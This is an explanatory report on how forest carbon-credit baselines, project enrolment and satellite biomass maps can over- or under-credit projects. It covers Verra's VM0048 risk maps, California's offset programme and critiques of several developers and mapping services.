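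Finally, Verra scales the map so that its predictions add up to the total, and sums the pixels inside each project. Suppose the unscaled map for the invented state predicts 30,000 hectares of deforestation a year. Verra then multiplies each pixel's prediction by 26,640 ÷ 30,000, or 0.888. For a project with 4,000 hectares at a predicted 1% a year and 6,000 hectares at 0.1%, this lowers the predicted loss from 46 hectares a year to about 41. The developer multiplies the scaled figure by its own carbon values to get baseline emissions.

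### Who makes the maps, and who can still influence them

Verra hires the contractors through public tenders and also contracts an independent expert to review their work. Verra reports that the mapping organisation CTrees and Clark University led the first maps. According to decarbonfuse's *Verra Selects Data Service Providers to Produce REDD Risk Maps* (2026), the next will come from Agresta, Space Intelligence, and a partnership between TerraCarbon and Clark. Several of the researchers who disputed the 2023 over-crediting estimates work for Space Intelligence, but that isn't evidence that its maps will be flawed. Developers receive the data for their allocation after paying Verra a fee, and anyone can get a coarser version for free.

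No contractor earns more when a particular project's baseline goes up. That is a large improvement, although the registry that chooses and pays the contractors still collects a fee on every credit. During consultation, some developers objected that they didn't know how much they would pay for data, how long they would wait for it, or who would supply it. In its *VM0048 VMD0055 Summary of Public Comments*, Verra acknowledges the risk of bottlenecks and invites developers to apply to become data providers themselves. A developer that supplied data for a jurisdiction where it had projects would bring back the old conflict of interest.

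Developers can also submit evidence. The contractor must answer every submission and keep any sample-plot observations that meet the standard, but it may decline risk-factor maps and modelling ideas unless they are official government data. A developer can also offer its own forest map of the project and the surrounding belt. Verra must use that map instead of the official one if it scores at least five percentage points higher on both forest and deforestation, when both maps are tested on the same sample of points within the area the developer's map covers.

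This test blocks crude attempts to redraw the forest map. It is less effective against selective submission, because a developer can check the free version of the official data and submit nothing if the errors are in its favour. The three-week comment period on provisional maps has the same weakness, since developers have a reason to report errors that lower their baselines but not errors that inflate them. A reviewer could compensate by checking areas with unusually high allocations as carefully as areas that draw complaints.

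### The new method in 2026

Verra published VM0048 in November 2023 and its first final maps, for the Brazilian states of Pará and Mato Grosso, in June 2025. By May 2026 it had finished nine jurisdictions, adding the Brazilian states of Acre, Amazonas and Rondônia, all of Peru, Colombia and Cambodia, and the province of Mai Ndombe in the Democratic Republic of Congo. It expected to finish Guatemala in the third quarter. Tanzania, Kenya and Zambia have proved harder to map because their dryland trees are sparse, and Verra postponed the provisional data for Kenya and Zambia to early 2027.

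Some of these forecasts appeared after the years they cover. Verra's timetable gives Pará and Mato Grosso a baseline for 2019 to 2024, based on clearing between 2009 and 2018, but the final maps came out five months after the period ended. Colombia's baseline for 2020 to 2025 became final in May 2026. A forecast published that late cannot give investors certainty in advance, which is the main argument for forecasting. It also lets a developer compare the baseline with the clearing that actually occurred before deciding whether to enrol.

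No credits had been issued under the new method by mid-April 2026. Calyx Global counted 97 existing projects that would have to move to it and 25 new ones listed under it. It estimated an average cut of 40% in credits for 15 Brazilian projects, but almost half could lose 50% or more, some could lose 90%, and a few could gain slightly. Verra issued corrections to VMD0055 on 13 May 2026 and requires every project that uses the module to follow them.

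The method already had the market's main quality label. The Integrity Council for the Voluntary Carbon Market (ICVCM), an independent body that assesses crediting methods against its Core Carbon Principles, approved VM0048 on 11 November 2024. ICVCM's *Decision on the approval of a carbon-credit Category* (2025) limits the approval to unplanned deforestation under version 1.1 of VMD0055, and a clarification a year later confirmed that the approval covers certain projects nested within government programmes. Verra had not released even a provisional risk map when the council voted, so the council judged the written procedure without any evidence on the baselines it would produce.

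Calyx Global welcomed the method but argued that it strictly fell short of the council's principles, because nobody estimates the uncertainty of the risk model or deducts it from the credits. The 5.2% ceiling described above covers only the sampling error in the total. A project's baseline depends just as much on how the map divides that total, and a map that is accurate across a state can still be badly wrong for one forest. By April 2026 Calyx Global had found that the maps agreed closely with its own assessments, but it still considered the treatment of uncertainty incomplete. It also pointed out that the maps tend to treat all forest as facing the same risks. A well-guarded state reserve at the edge of a deforestation frontier can receive the same predicted loss as the unprotected forest beside it.

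A different problem is that the ten-year average sets the baseline too high when clearing is falling. Suppose a state's annual loss drops in equal steps from 40,000 to 22,000 hectares over the reference period, for an average of 31,000. If the decline continues at the same rate, the next six years average 15,000, so the official baseline for the whole state is more than twice what it should be. When clearing is rising, the baseline is too low and good projects are underpaid. Swinfield and colleagues cite studies of jurisdictions without any programme in which measured clearing differed from the forecast by up to 100%. Verra has assumed that few jurisdictions show a clear downward trend, but Calyx Global sees declines in parts of the Amazon and wants that assumption revisited.

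Lower baselines can also make projects unprofitable. Calyx Global estimated in 2024 that at least a third of REDD projects were not reducing deforestation at all, and warned that some developers would abandon projects that no longer paid. Verra could then have to cancel credits from the shared buffer to cover the abandoned projects, though under its rules it might take up to 15 years to recognise that a project had become inactive.

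### Measuring the baseline afterwards

PACT, the pixel-matching procedure that Swinfield's team used to evaluate old projects, could also set the baseline for new credits. At each verification, the project would earn credits for the difference between measured clearing on the matched land and on its own land. Before pairing pixels, PACT discards any that fall outside the project's range by more than 200 metres of elevation, 2.5 degrees of slope, 10 minutes of travel time or 10 percentage points of surrounding cover. It uses each control pixel only once in a sample.

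The table below compares the two approaches for the 10,000-hectare forest. The project prevents a quarter of the clearing every year, and the forecast of 40 hectares is correct on average.

| Year | Clearing on matched land (hectares) | Clearing in the project | Saving against the fixed forecast | Saving against matched land |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Quiet | 20 | 15 | 25 | 5 |
| Ordinary | 40 | 30 | 10 | 10 |
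| Land rush | 60 | 45 | −5 | 15 |

Both columns of savings add up to 30, so a correct forecast gives the right total in the end, as long as the registry deducts the bad year's shortfall. But the project earns the most in the year when it did least, and nothing in the year when it did most. If clearing in the region keeps falling, there is no bad year to cancel the excess.

Developers and their investors still have a fair argument for the forecast. With a fixed baseline, they know what level of clearing they have to stay below and can estimate, before spending anything, how many credits a given level of protection will earn. Under matching, a project can meet all its targets and still earn few credits because clearing also slowed elsewhere. Swinfield and colleagues respond that matching need not delay the credits, since developers already have to wait for measurements of clearing inside the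 project. They suggest that buyers spread purchases over several projects, or that issuers hold back some credits to cover the uncertainty. Those measures mostly help buyers. A community that depends on one forest cannot spread its risk, so fewer such projects will start unless someone guarantees the community a minimum payment.

Other kinds of forest project have already made the change. VM0045, Verra's method for improved management of working forests, uses plots from national forest inventories as matched controls and updates the baseline as new measurements arrive. Verra issued 18,326 credits to a programme for family-owned forests in the central Appalachians, the first under VM0045 to carry the Integrity Council's label (Verra, 2025). Methods for tree planting are also adopting matched baselines, in which the control land shows how much would have grown back unaided. In April 2026, Verra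 approved 230,120 credits for a project in Brazil's Cerrado savanna, the first under its planting method, VM0047. In the Amazon, the certifier Isometric has issued credits for reforestation by the company Mombak (ESG Post, *Mombak and Isometric issue world’s first dynamic-baseline Amazon reforestation credits*). Swinfield and colleagues suggest that avoided-deforestation methods have been slow to switch because the yield of credits is hard to predict, and because switching would expose how far existing projects were over-credited.

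Leakage can distort the baseline by increasing clearing in the control areas. Suppose the project stops 10 hectares of clearing and 5 of them move to other forest. If the controls are a neighbouring block of 10,000 hectares, that block now loses 5 hectares more than it otherwise would, and the project appears to have saved 15 hectares when the true net saving is 5. If the same 5 hectares were spread over a million hectares of potential controls, the distortion would almost vanish, although the registry must still deduct the leakage itself. PACT therefore searches widely for controls and avoids land near REDD+ projects. Distance is only a partial remedy when displacement works through timber or beef prices, because the extra clearing can then happen anywhere that supplies the same market.

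Distance also makes the controls hard to manipulate. A developer would gain if more forest disappeared on the matched land, but PACT samples at random from a very large pool, so a few deliberate clearings would barely move the average. The analyst has far more influence than someone clearing forest, because the analyst chooses which map to use, what counts as forest and which characteristics to match. A developer who could try many combinations and submit the most favourable would regain much of the freedom that VM0048 took away. A registry can prevent this by fixing the settings before the results are known and giving the calculation to someone the developer does not pay.

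The data must also predate the project. PACT's travel times date from 2019, after most of the projects it evaluated had begun. If a project had built a road by then, it would look more accessible than it was at the start, and the matching would pair it with more accessible land and give it a higher baseline. A project that had kept a road out would look more remote and get too low a baseline, so it would receive too little credit for its success.

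## Deciding which land may enrol

Even if a registry doesn't let developers set the baseline, landowners still choose whether to join. They know more about their plans than the registry does, so enrolment can skew towards those the rules overpay. Economists call this adverse selection, and it can produce worthless credits even when the baseline prediction is right on average.

Suppose 1,000 owners each have a forest holding 1,000 tonnes of CO2, and a model predicts that each owner will cut 10% of their forest this year. Half plan to cut 20% and half plan to cut nothing, so the prediction is correct on average but wrong for every owner. An owner who joins and cuts nothing receives 100 credits.

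| Who enrols | Credits issued | Tonnes really saved |
|---|---|---|
| Everyone | 100,000 | 100,000 |
| Only owners who planned to cut | 50,000 | 100,000 |
| Only owners with no plans to cut | 50,000 | 0 |

Now suppose that timber earns an owner $10 for each tonne of CO2 in the wood. Owners who planned to cut their trees would give up $2,000 for 100 credits, so joining pays only if credits sell for more than $20. Owners who had no plans to cut gain at any price. If credits sell for $12, only these owners join, and their credits represent no avoided emissions.

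An ordinary accuracy test before enrolment would miss the problem, because the model's prediction of 10% would match the 10% that owners as a whole cut. After enrolment, satellites would correctly show every enrolled forest still standing. More data about soils, roads and timber prices would help only if it distinguished the two kinds of owner.

A blanket deduction can make things worse. If the registry withholds 20% of the credits to allow for empty ones, owners who planned to cut trees need a price above $25 per credit to join, instead of $20. At $22, everyone would have joined without the deduction, and the total number of credits would have been correct. With the deduction, only the owners who had no plans to cut join.

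### Errors that select themselves

A registry can also overpay for land when no one has information that it lacks. Suppose it admits forest only if a map puts the forest's carbon above a cut-off. True carbon varies between forests with variance t², and the map adds an independent error with mean zero and variance s². If both follow a bell curve, so do the mapped values, with variance t² + s².

A forest that the map places d tonnes above the average has an expected error of d × s²/(t² + s²), because errors supply that fraction of the variation. Among the admitted forests, d averages √(t² + s²) × h(z). Here z is the cut-off measured in standard deviations of the mapped values, and h(z) is the normal hazard, the height of the standard bell curve at z divided by the area to its right. Multiplying the two gives

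mean error of admitted land = s²/√(t² + s²) × h(z)

If t and s are both 20 tonnes per hectare, the first factor is 400 ÷ 28.3, or 14.1. If the registry admits the top half of the land, h is 0.80 and the map overstates the admitted forests by about 11 tonnes per hectare. If it admits only the top tenth, h is 1.75 and the overstatement is about 25 tonnes, which is half of the roughly 50 tonnes by which those forests appear to exceed the average. A stricter cut-off therefore selects better land but makes the figures for that land less accurate.

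The simplest remedy is to measure the admitted land again with an independent method and credit only the second result. Running the same model on a new image may repeat the mistake. A registry can also multiply each forest's apparent advantage by t²/(t² + s²), which is one half here. This correction assumes that forests were admitted on their mapped values alone. A developer with its own field plots could look for places where the map is too high, and the average error could then be larger than the formula predicts.

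### California's regional averages

Even when a project's own trees are measured correctly, the regional average to which they are compared can be wrong, as it was in California. The state's cap-and-trade programme limits the emissions of large polluters but lets them cover a small part (6% for emissions from 2026 to 2030) with credits that come mostly from forests. Forest owners promise to store more carbon than they would have without the programme. At the start, they receive a large batch of credits equal, before deductions, to the carbon in the forest minus the average carbon in a 100-year baseline that they model themselves.

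That baseline average cannot fall below "common practice", the average carbon in similar forest types across the region. In *Systematic over-crediting in California's forest carbon offsets program*, Grayson Badgley and colleagues found that 89% of the projects they analysed had baselines within 5% of this floor. According to one project's documents, its developer used linear optimisation, a technique for finding the best solution within fixed limits, to get as close to the floor as possible. The regional average therefore determined most of the credits.

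Many of those averages combined different kinds of forest. The Southern Cascades region includes three zones whose mixed conifer forests hold an average of 150.5, 120.6 and 100.6 tonnes of CO2 per acre. The regional average was 121.8, so a typical forest in the wettest zone qualified for credits on 28.7 tonnes per acre without holding more carbon than its neighbours. Projects clustered in that zone. In New Mexico, a project of mainly Douglas fir and ponderosa pine enrolled as pinyon and juniper woodland, for which the rules set the average at zero. It earned 4.4 million upfront credits, although it held less carbon than the average for its actual forest types.

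Badgley and colleagues recalculated the averages with a classification model that matched each project's tree species to plots of the same forest type in the national forest inventory. For 65 projects with 102.1 million upfront credits, they estimated net over-crediting of 30.0 million tonnes (90% interval 20.5 to 38.6 million), or 29.4% of those credits. The programme's whole buffer held 24.6 million credits in October 2020.

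A few projects came out as under-credited, including some redwood forests where past logging had let tanoak, a less valuable tree, take over. The classifier compared them with tanoak forest, which stores less carbon on average than redwood forest, even though the redwoods may grow back. More importantly, the researchers favoured projects by assuming that every owner would have logged without the programme, as ProPublica pointed out in its account of the study. Their 29.4% therefore leaves out the owners in the first example, who never planned to cut.

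The regulator, the California Air Resources Board (CARB), rejected the study. In *California's Compliance Offset Program* (2021), CARB objected that the researchers had tested one element of the rules and ignored the legal and financial limits on each baseline and the differences between productive and unproductive sites. It also objected that small samples of plots made the alternative averages uncertain to an unknown degree. This last objection is weak, since the published interval includes the sampling error in the plots. The objection about legal and financial limits is also weak, because those limits can't have constrained logging much in baselines that already sat at the floor. Site productivity is a fairer concern, since better land can naturally hold more carbon.

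More broadly, CARB argues that a regulator needs rules it can apply. A spokesman, Dave Clegern, told the journalist James Temple that it would be impractical "to essentially read the mind of each project developer", and noted that an appeal court had upheld the agency's approach. But a lawful rule can still attract the wrong forests. The study did not examine developers' intent, and clustering would appear whether developers sought out favourable averages or owners of carbon-rich land simply found that they qualified.

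### Whether owners changed what they did

Satellite records can help show whether enrolment changed anything. *Using remote sensing to quantify the additional climate benefits* (Coffield, Vo and colleagues, 2022) compared 37 projects in California with surrounding private forest, the wider region and land matched on climate and productivity. Before the programme, carbon had been growing by 1.0 to 1.1% a year in coastal projects, their surroundings and the coastal region. That makes it hard to believe baselines that assume owners would otherwise log carbon-rich forest down to the regional average.

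The researchers could also compare the years before and after enrolment for 16 projects that began by 2014. Carbon accumulation slowed in 12 of them, but it was also slowing across northern California. Harvesting rose slightly on land owned by Sierra Pacific Industries, a large timber company, and fell slightly in the other projects. Neither change was statistically significant.

Two companies had apparently chosen their land in opposite ways:

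| Owner | Land in active or proposed projects | The owner's other land in California |
|---|---|---|
| Green Diamond | 35.2% tanoak and 4.3% redwood, with less past harvesting | 17.9% tanoak and 25.2% redwood |
| Sierra Pacific | 27% more harvesting from 1986 to 2012 | Less harvesting |

Green Diamond's choice of land earns credits for not cutting trees that few buyers want, and Sierra Pacific's earns credits for regrowth that would follow logging anyway. Coffield and colleagues say Sierra Pacific's choice may have a more innocent explanation, because productive land is logged more and regrows faster.

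This evidence covers only the first years of projects that must keep their carbon for a century. The carbon maps ended in 2017, and the harvest map recorded whether people had cut trees in a pixel but not how heavily. Badgley was also a co-author, so the study is not independent of the earlier one. Still, *Systematic assessment of the achieved emission reductions of carbon crediting projects* reviews two studies of 106 projects under California's rules and reports that neither found significant reductions. The larger study covered 90 projects across the United States over their first five years. *Academics once again find California forest offset protocol lacks additionality* (Pinto, 2023) reports that CARB pointed to potential biases in that study. A non-significant result doesn't prove that the projects had no effect, but the state had issued most of the credits at the start, before anyone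 could have observed a benefit.

The programme's future is still in dispute. CATF (2025), a Clean Air Task Force assessment, found that California's rules could produce high-quality credits but needed to be stricter. That same month, two Berkeley professors urged lawmakers to end the offset programme, according to Mulkern's *California should end its emissions offset program, researchers say* (2025). In May 2026, CARB was still taking comments on amendments to the wider scheme, now called Cap-and-Invest. The forestry investor New Forests submitted its comments that month in *Proposed 15-Day Amendments to the California Cap on Greenhouse Gas Emissions* (2026).

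### Drawing the boundary around the trees

Even when owners can't choose the regional average, they can draw the project's boundaries. Finite Carbon, a developer that the oil company BP bought in 2020, sells most of its credits through California's programme. The newsroom SourceMaterial commissioned the rating agency Renoster to examine some of Finite Carbon's projects by satellite. Floodlight's *BP-owned company is selling carbon credits on trees that aren't in danger* reports Renoster's conclusion that about 79% of the credits it examined should not exist.

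Renoster gave its harshest verdict, a score of zero, to a 165,000-acre project in Alaska owned by Sealaska, an Alaska Native corporation. Sealaska had already logged most of the surrounding land. The project's boundary followed thousands of small patches of surviving trees in ravines and along roads, rivers and coasts, including fewer than 50 trees on one small island. Leaving out the cleared land also keeps the project's carbon per acre high, which helps the project when it is compared with a regional average. Renoster called the boundaries an intentional way around the rules but accepted that California may permit them.

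Finite Carbon did not answer specific questions, but said that independent auditors had verified all its projects in the programme, that the projects followed the rules and that CARB had approved them. Sealaska's representatives said that the trees were legal to cut and had value, and a former executive recalled a time when helicopters were cheap enough to use even for low-grade logs. Elias Ayrey, Renoster's head scientist, replied that most of the clear-cuts were over 20 years old, and that loggers would have taken the remaining trees then if that had been profitable. His inference is reasonable, though prices change. Records of helicopter logging on similar slopes nearby would be better evidence than either side's argument.

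Renoster also found over-crediting at a project in West Virginia, where it judged that many trees stood on slopes too steep to reach. The owner, Lyme Timber, replied that it had cut much less than the forest grew since buying the land in 2017. This doesn't show that carbon credits caused the restraint. CARB said that the state and a registered forester had resolved earlier concerns about the slopes.

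The most direct evidence about method comes from a proposal that the Hoopa Valley tribe in California declined. Members of the tribe told Floodlight that Finite Carbon approached them in 2012 and offered credits for managing their forest as they always had. Emails from a tribe member describe suggestions that the tribe rewrite its management plan to allow more logging in theory, so that it could earn credits by choosing not to log. Finite Carbon said it doesn't comment on projects that are not finalised. If the account is accurate, the tribe could have earned credits by changing only the written plan.

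### Paying owners to wait a year

Natural Capital Exchange (NCX), an American start-up, tried to avoid long baselines by paying owners to delay harvesting one year at a time. It used satellite-derived forest maps and a statistical model of how likely each forest was to be cut. The model was trained on repeated measurements of national inventory plots and included geographic, biological, economic and social factors. Mississippi State University Extension's *Natural Capital Exchange's Former Forest Carbon Credit Programs in Mississippi* describes an attractive offer for small owners, with no fees and a minimum of roughly 5 to 20 acres.

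NCX needed Verra's approval for its method, and Verra asked for comments on it in 2022. Carbon Market Watch (2022), a campaign group, pointed out that any owner could run the model on their own land and join only if it predicted a larger harvest than they had planned. Such estimates are not difficult to compute. The patent *On-demand estimation of potential carbon credit production for a forested area* describes a system that starts from a property's boundary, builds a statistical baseline and compares it with other ways of managing the forest.

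In comments that Verra published alongside NCX's replies, William Sonnenfeld, a forestry consultant, wrote that NCX had helped an owner sell credits on an eight-year-old pine plantation, which nobody would normally harvest for many more years. Tom Colgan, a forester in Maine, objected that small owners often cut to pay for medical care or college, or never cut at all, and that an economic model could not predict what a given owner would do.

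NCX replied that only forest truly at risk of harvest in the next year was eligible. It required owners to enrol all their eligible land so that they couldn't move the harvest elsewhere on the property. NCX said this rule could make it look as though unmarketable trees counted towards the risk. It also recalculated the risk every year and promised to publish tests of the model's accuracy. Enrolling whole properties prevents owners from picking their best acres, but it doesn't affect which owners join. A model could pass every test of average accuracy and still leave that problem unsolved. Sonnenfeld addressed it more directly by proposing that auditors compare enrolled forests with similar ones nearby, because if the neighbours were also delaying harvest, the payment had probably changed nothing.

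Carbon Market Watch found a second way the draft method could award credits that represented no real carbon savings. If an owner could not make up a postponed harvest later, the method kept the postponed timber in the baseline year after year. An owner who deferred 10% of the harvest each year would receive credits in the tenth year as if they had deferred that year's whole harvest.

Verra dropped the method over a separate dispute about how to credit temporary carbon storage. NCX treated 30.8 tonnes of CO2 stored for one year as equal to one tonne kept out of the air permanently. *A critique of NCX's carbon accounting methods* (Cullenward, Chay and Badgley, 2022) showed that this figure depended on discounting future harm by 3.3% a year. Without discounting, over a 100-year horizon, it would take about 130 tonnes stored for a year to match one tonne kept out permanently. Verra then decided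 not to proceed with this kind of accounting and never fully assessed the method. NCX continued independently for a while but ended the programme in 2023 (Quantum Commodity Intelligence, *NCX terminates harvest deferral scheme, pivots business model*, 2023).

The critics established that owners had the incentive and the means to enrol forest they did not plan to harvest, and the plantation suggests that at least one doubtful forest was enrolled. NCX's closure does not prove that adverse selection ruined it, because nobody can tell how common such cases were without a record of owners' harvest plans from before they saw an offer.

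### Published risk maps and the choice of date

Verra's new risk maps give developers of tropical projects a similar opportunity. Verra offers the free version so that developers can judge whether registering is feasible, which investors need to know. The free maps also let developers compare the predicted clearing with what they know about a particular forest before they commit.

The rule that all allocations must add up to the jurisdiction's total doesn't prevent this. For example, two forests might each have a predicted loss of 50 hectares a year, when without a project they would actually lose 20 and 80. The predicted total of 100 is correct, but if only the owner of the first forest enrols and then does nothing, the project is credited with saving 30 hectares a year. The second forest's loss is underestimated by the same amount, but because that forest isn't enrolled, the error doesn't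 offset the first project's credits.

Critics of the method have called this selection bias. Verra replies that these critics assume developers have much better data on deforestation risk than Verra does, and that it updates baselines every four to six years. But selection bias requires only that a developer know a few facts that the map leaves out about one forest, such as whether the owner employs guards or has turned down offers from ranchers. Updates will eventually correct some errors, but the developer keeps the credits from the years before.

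Governments that enter whole states or countries may also be able to choose when they enter. Suppose a state normally loses 30,000 hectares a year, but loses 50,000 a year during a five-year land boom. If it enters just after the boom and its baseline is the average of the last ten years, that baseline is 40,000. Clearing then returns to normal, and over six years the state earns credits for 60,000 hectares without any new policy. If it had entered before the boom, it would have earned nothing. Badgley and colleagues cite work by the economist Millard-Ball on this kind of adverse selection in crediting programmes that whole sectors can choose to join.

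Critics say that ten-year averages lead to overpayment where clearing is already falling. Verra replies that clearing does not decline without investment. However, it would do so at the end of a land boom.

Developers may select land by risk map or enrol it after a boom, but both remain predictions because Verra had issued no credits under the new method by mid-April 2026. The early filings by existing projects suggest that developers respond to dates, but not that they pick land where the maps are wrong. Researchers could test for that by comparing new projects with unenrolled forest that the map rated at the same risk. They would measure how much forest each lost after the map's reference period ended but before the projects began. If the land that later enrolled had already been losing less, the developers had chosen forests where the map overstated the risk, whether or not they knew it.

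## Estimating carbon from images and sensors

Once land is enrolled, someone has to work out how much carbon it holds, and any error carries over into the credits. The only direct way to measure a tree's biomass (the dry mass of its trunk, branches and leaves) is to cut it down and weigh it. Every figure for a living forest is therefore an estimate, usually based on several earlier estimates.

### From tree trunks to maps

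The standard equations that turn a crew's measurements into biomass, known as allometric equations, come from trees that researchers have felled and weighed. Reiersen, Dao and colleagues (2022), in *ReforesTree*, used published equations for tree crops in Ecuador. For a fruit tree with a trunk D centimetres across, the biomass in kilograms is

biomass = 0.1466 × D^2.223

The fruit-tree equation gives 24.5 kg of biomass for a trunk 10 centimetres in diameter, compared with 11.5 kg for cacao and 4 kg for banana. A crew that recorded banana plants of that size as fruit trees would multiply their estimated carbon by about six. Because the fruit-tree equation raises diameter to a power, measuring a trunk 5% too wide adds about 11% to the biomass estimate. Sialelli, Scheibenreif and colleagues (2026) note in *Multi-Modal, Multi-Temporal Geospatial Foundation Models Improve Global Above-Ground Biomass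 Estimation* that databases list thousands of such equations and that the choice among them matters.

Field crews can measure only a small part of a large forest, so lidar extends their measurements by timing laser pulses that bounce off the leaves and the ground, which gives the height of the canopy. GEDI, a NASA lidar in orbit, has sampled spots about 25 metres across, and equations fitted to field plots convert its readings into biomass estimates. A model trained to predict these estimates from satellite images of the same spots can then fill the gaps between them. Sialelli and colleagues used about 16 million pairs of satellite images and GEDI estimates from 11 regions, including French Guiana, Ghana and Nepal.

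The GEDI values used as the model's reference data are also estimates with their own errors, as *Interpolation of GEDI Biomass Estimates with Calibrated Uncertainty Quantification* (2026) acknowledges. A model that reproduced them perfectly would still repeat every error that came from the equations and plots used to produce them.

Credits are measured in tonnes of carbon dioxide, so biomass estimates need one more conversion. *Forest Carbon Diligence*, by Anderson, Joseph and colleagues, describes a carbon map by the satellite company Planet Labs that treats 47.6% of biomass as carbon. Each tonne of carbon corresponds to 3.67 tonnes of CO2, so a tonne of biomass corresponds to about 1.75 tonnes of CO2. The invented forest from earlier, with 400 tonnes of CO2 per hectare, would hold about 229 tonnes of biomass per hectare if all its carbon were above ground.

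### How accurate the maps are

The usual score for a biomass map is the root mean square error, the square root of the average squared error, which gives large mistakes extra weight. Sialelli and colleagues compared a conventional model trained only for this job with 13 foundation models (large networks trained on satellite data without labels, which others can adapt to many tasks). The best model used AlphaEarth Foundations and had an error of 50.8 tonnes of biomass per hectare, or about 89 tonnes of CO2. That was about 5% lower than the conventional model's error of 53.7 tonnes, but 11 of the 13 foundation models did worse than the conventional one. Planet's commercial map had a similar error of about 55 tonnes in the company's own tests.

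Accuracy can fall where a model has no local training data. In South Asia, a model using AlphaEarth had an error of 70 tonnes when its training data included the region and 99 tonnes when it did not.

A project's credits depend on its total carbon, and random errors in individual pixels cancel when many pixels are added up. Biomass errors cancel much less, because neighbouring pixels tend to be wrong in the same direction. A square kilometre contains about 1,100 of Planet's 30-metre pixels. If their errors were independent, averaging them would reduce an error of 55 tonnes to less than 2. Anderson and colleagues report a fall to only 31 tonnes, though some of the remaining error comes from the GEDI averages they compared against.

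*A quantitative evaluation of forest aboveground biomass density map products in Oregon* (Hudak, Bakken and colleagues, 2026) compared ten types of published map with ground measurements at several scales.

| Area compared | Average size (hectares) | Error of the best map (tonnes per hectare) | Error of the worst map |
|---|---|---|---|
| County | 639,000 | 27 | 64 |
| Hexagonal survey cell | 64,000 | 57 | 79 |
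| Forest stand | 18 | 85 | 149 |

Most forest projects are far smaller than an Oregon county, so the errors in the lower rows are more relevant to them. The best map also changes with scale. Maps based on Landsat satellite images came closest for counties, and maps based on airborne lidar came closest for stands.

Some maps were biased in one direction. Across the stands, the European Space Agency's global map averaged 47 tonnes per hectare too low, and maps from an ecosystem model averaged 95 tonnes too high. A developer free to choose among published maps could therefore change its carbon figure greatly without any change in the forest. A registry can prevent this by specifying the map before anyone enrols, but its estimates will then include that map's bias.

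Maps can also misstate change over time. Two of the Oregon products map biomass for every year from 2000 to 2016, and both show a slow rise that the ground measurements do not. Hudak and colleagues suspect the sensors because the visible bands of the Landsat images drifted in a similar way, but they have not tested this. A registry that issued credits for growth on either map would have credited that unsupported rise.

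Planet's map has a related weakness within individual sites. When Anderson and colleagues pooled measurements from 55 American research sites, their model explained 76% of the variation in canopy height, but it explained an average of 36% within a single site in a single year. The model can easily distinguish tall forest from scrub a thousand kilometres away, but it is much worse at distinguishing neighbouring hillsides, as projects often need it to do.

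### Why sparse land looks fuller and dense forest emptier

A model trained to minimise squared error does best by predicting the average biomass of all the training sites that look like the one in front of it. When the imagery contains little information about biomass, that prediction lies close to the average for the whole training set. In a simple version, the mapped value is on average

mapped = m + k × (true − m)

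where m is the overall average and k is between 0 and 1. Suppose that m is 100 tonnes per hectare and k is 0.6.

| Land | True biomass (tonnes per hectare) | Mapped biomass |
|---|---|---|
| Sparse woodland | 20 | 52 |
| The same woodland after regrowth | 80 | 88 |
| Dense forest | 300 | 220 |
| The same forest after logging | 240 | 184 |

The map shows more than double the sparse woodland's actual carbon, but only 36 of the 60 tonnes that later grow there. It also shows only 36 of the 60 tonnes that loggers remove from the dense forest. Owners of sparse land are therefore overpaid if the registry credits the carbon standing on a given date, and underpaid if it credits growth. A project that lets loggers thin its dense forest avoids two-fifths of the deduction it should receive. These errors are in addition to the selection effect described earlier, in which land admitted for its high mapped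 carbon tends to be land whose carbon the map overestimates.

The same shrinkage affects comparisons between projects and control land. *Debiasing Machine Learning Predictions for Causal Inference Without Additional Ground Truth Data* (2025), which is about satellite maps of poverty, explains that shrinkage makes the measured effect of a programme too small even when researchers assign the programme at random.

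The imagery also loses sensitivity in dense forest, an effect called saturation. Ordinary satellite photographs record the top of the canopy, so once the canopy closes, a forest can add a lot of wood without looking different from above. Sialelli and colleagues found that all the models whose errors they broke down by biomass increasingly underestimated it above 200 tonnes per hectare. The invented forest, at 229 tonnes per hectare, is above that level. In one rainforest area of French Guiana, their best model had an error of 104 tonnes per hectare. Planet's map also underestimates carbon in carbon-dense forest.

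*Validating remotely sensed biomass estimates with forest inventory data* (2025) compared maps by the company terraPulse with official field data from Utah, Nevada and Washington. The two agreed closely over 64,000-hectare cells, but the maps showed a milder form of the same pattern, slightly overestimating low biomass and underestimating high biomass.

Long-wavelength radar passes through leaves and responds to trunks and branches, so it saturates at a higher biomass. But in Oregon's heavy forests, the maps that relied mainly on radar agreed least well with ground measurements.

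### Six small sites in Ecuador

In 2020, crews measured every live tree on six farm plots in coastal Ecuador (4,663 trees on 3.2 hectares) and flew a drone over the plots. Reiersen and colleagues then compared the field total with three satellite maps and with their own model, which estimated each tree's biomass from the drone images. The comparison was an early warning about satellite maps, though it was somewhat unfair to them.

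| Source | Total biomass (tonnes) | Ratio to the field total |
|---|---|---|
| Field measurements | 66 | 1 |
| Global Forest Watch map, 30-metre pixels | 331 | 5.0 |
| Combined global map, 300-metre pixels | 413 | 6.3 |
| Radar, optical and lidar map, 100-metre pixels | 89 | 1.3 |
| Drone model | 65 | 1.0 |

The Global Forest Watch map shows conditions in 2000, but farmers planted these trees between 2016 and 2019, so some of the map's excess may be older vegetation that stood there in 2000. A 300-metre pixel covers 9 hectares, so a half-hectare plot is assigned the average value of its surroundings. These maps were unsuitable for crediting such plots, but the comparison doesn't show that satellite maps generally overstate carbon fivefold.

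The drone model's near-perfect total also overstates its accuracy. The researchers trained it on trees from the same six sites, and its errors happened to cancel. For example, it estimated 8 tonnes at a site with 15 and 9 tonnes at a site with 5.

In *Tackling the Overestimation of Forest Carbon with Deep Learning on Aerial Imagery*, Reiersen, Dao and colleagues (2021) had earlier reported that the Global Forest Watch map overstated biomass per hectare by factors of 1.1 to 9.2 at the six sites. The field data also differ between the two papers. The earlier figures imply about 10 tonnes for the first site, whereas the later paper gives 8 tonnes for the same 743 trees.

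### Services in use and the plots behind them

Several organisations besides Planet now offer biomass estimates to the carbon market. CTrees, which helped to make Verra's first risk maps, describes its radar and optical carbon maps in *AGB Carbon*. The rating agency Sylvera scans forests with lidar at several scales and uses the results to train satellite models. *Mapping Forest Structure* (Rodríguez-Veiga, 2025) reports errors below 9% at project scale for this method. That is Sylvera's own figure, and it is far lower than the errors found in Oregon, where researchers were testing other people's maps.

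Such services can expose inflated claims. Sylvera's *Biomass Case Study* (2025) reports that a Brazilian agroforestry project of just over 300 hectares overstated its carbon removals by about 50%. The company also found that drought had killed many of the trees while buyers kept retiring the credits. Sylvera sells the data behind these findings, so they would be more convincing if an independent field survey confirmed them.

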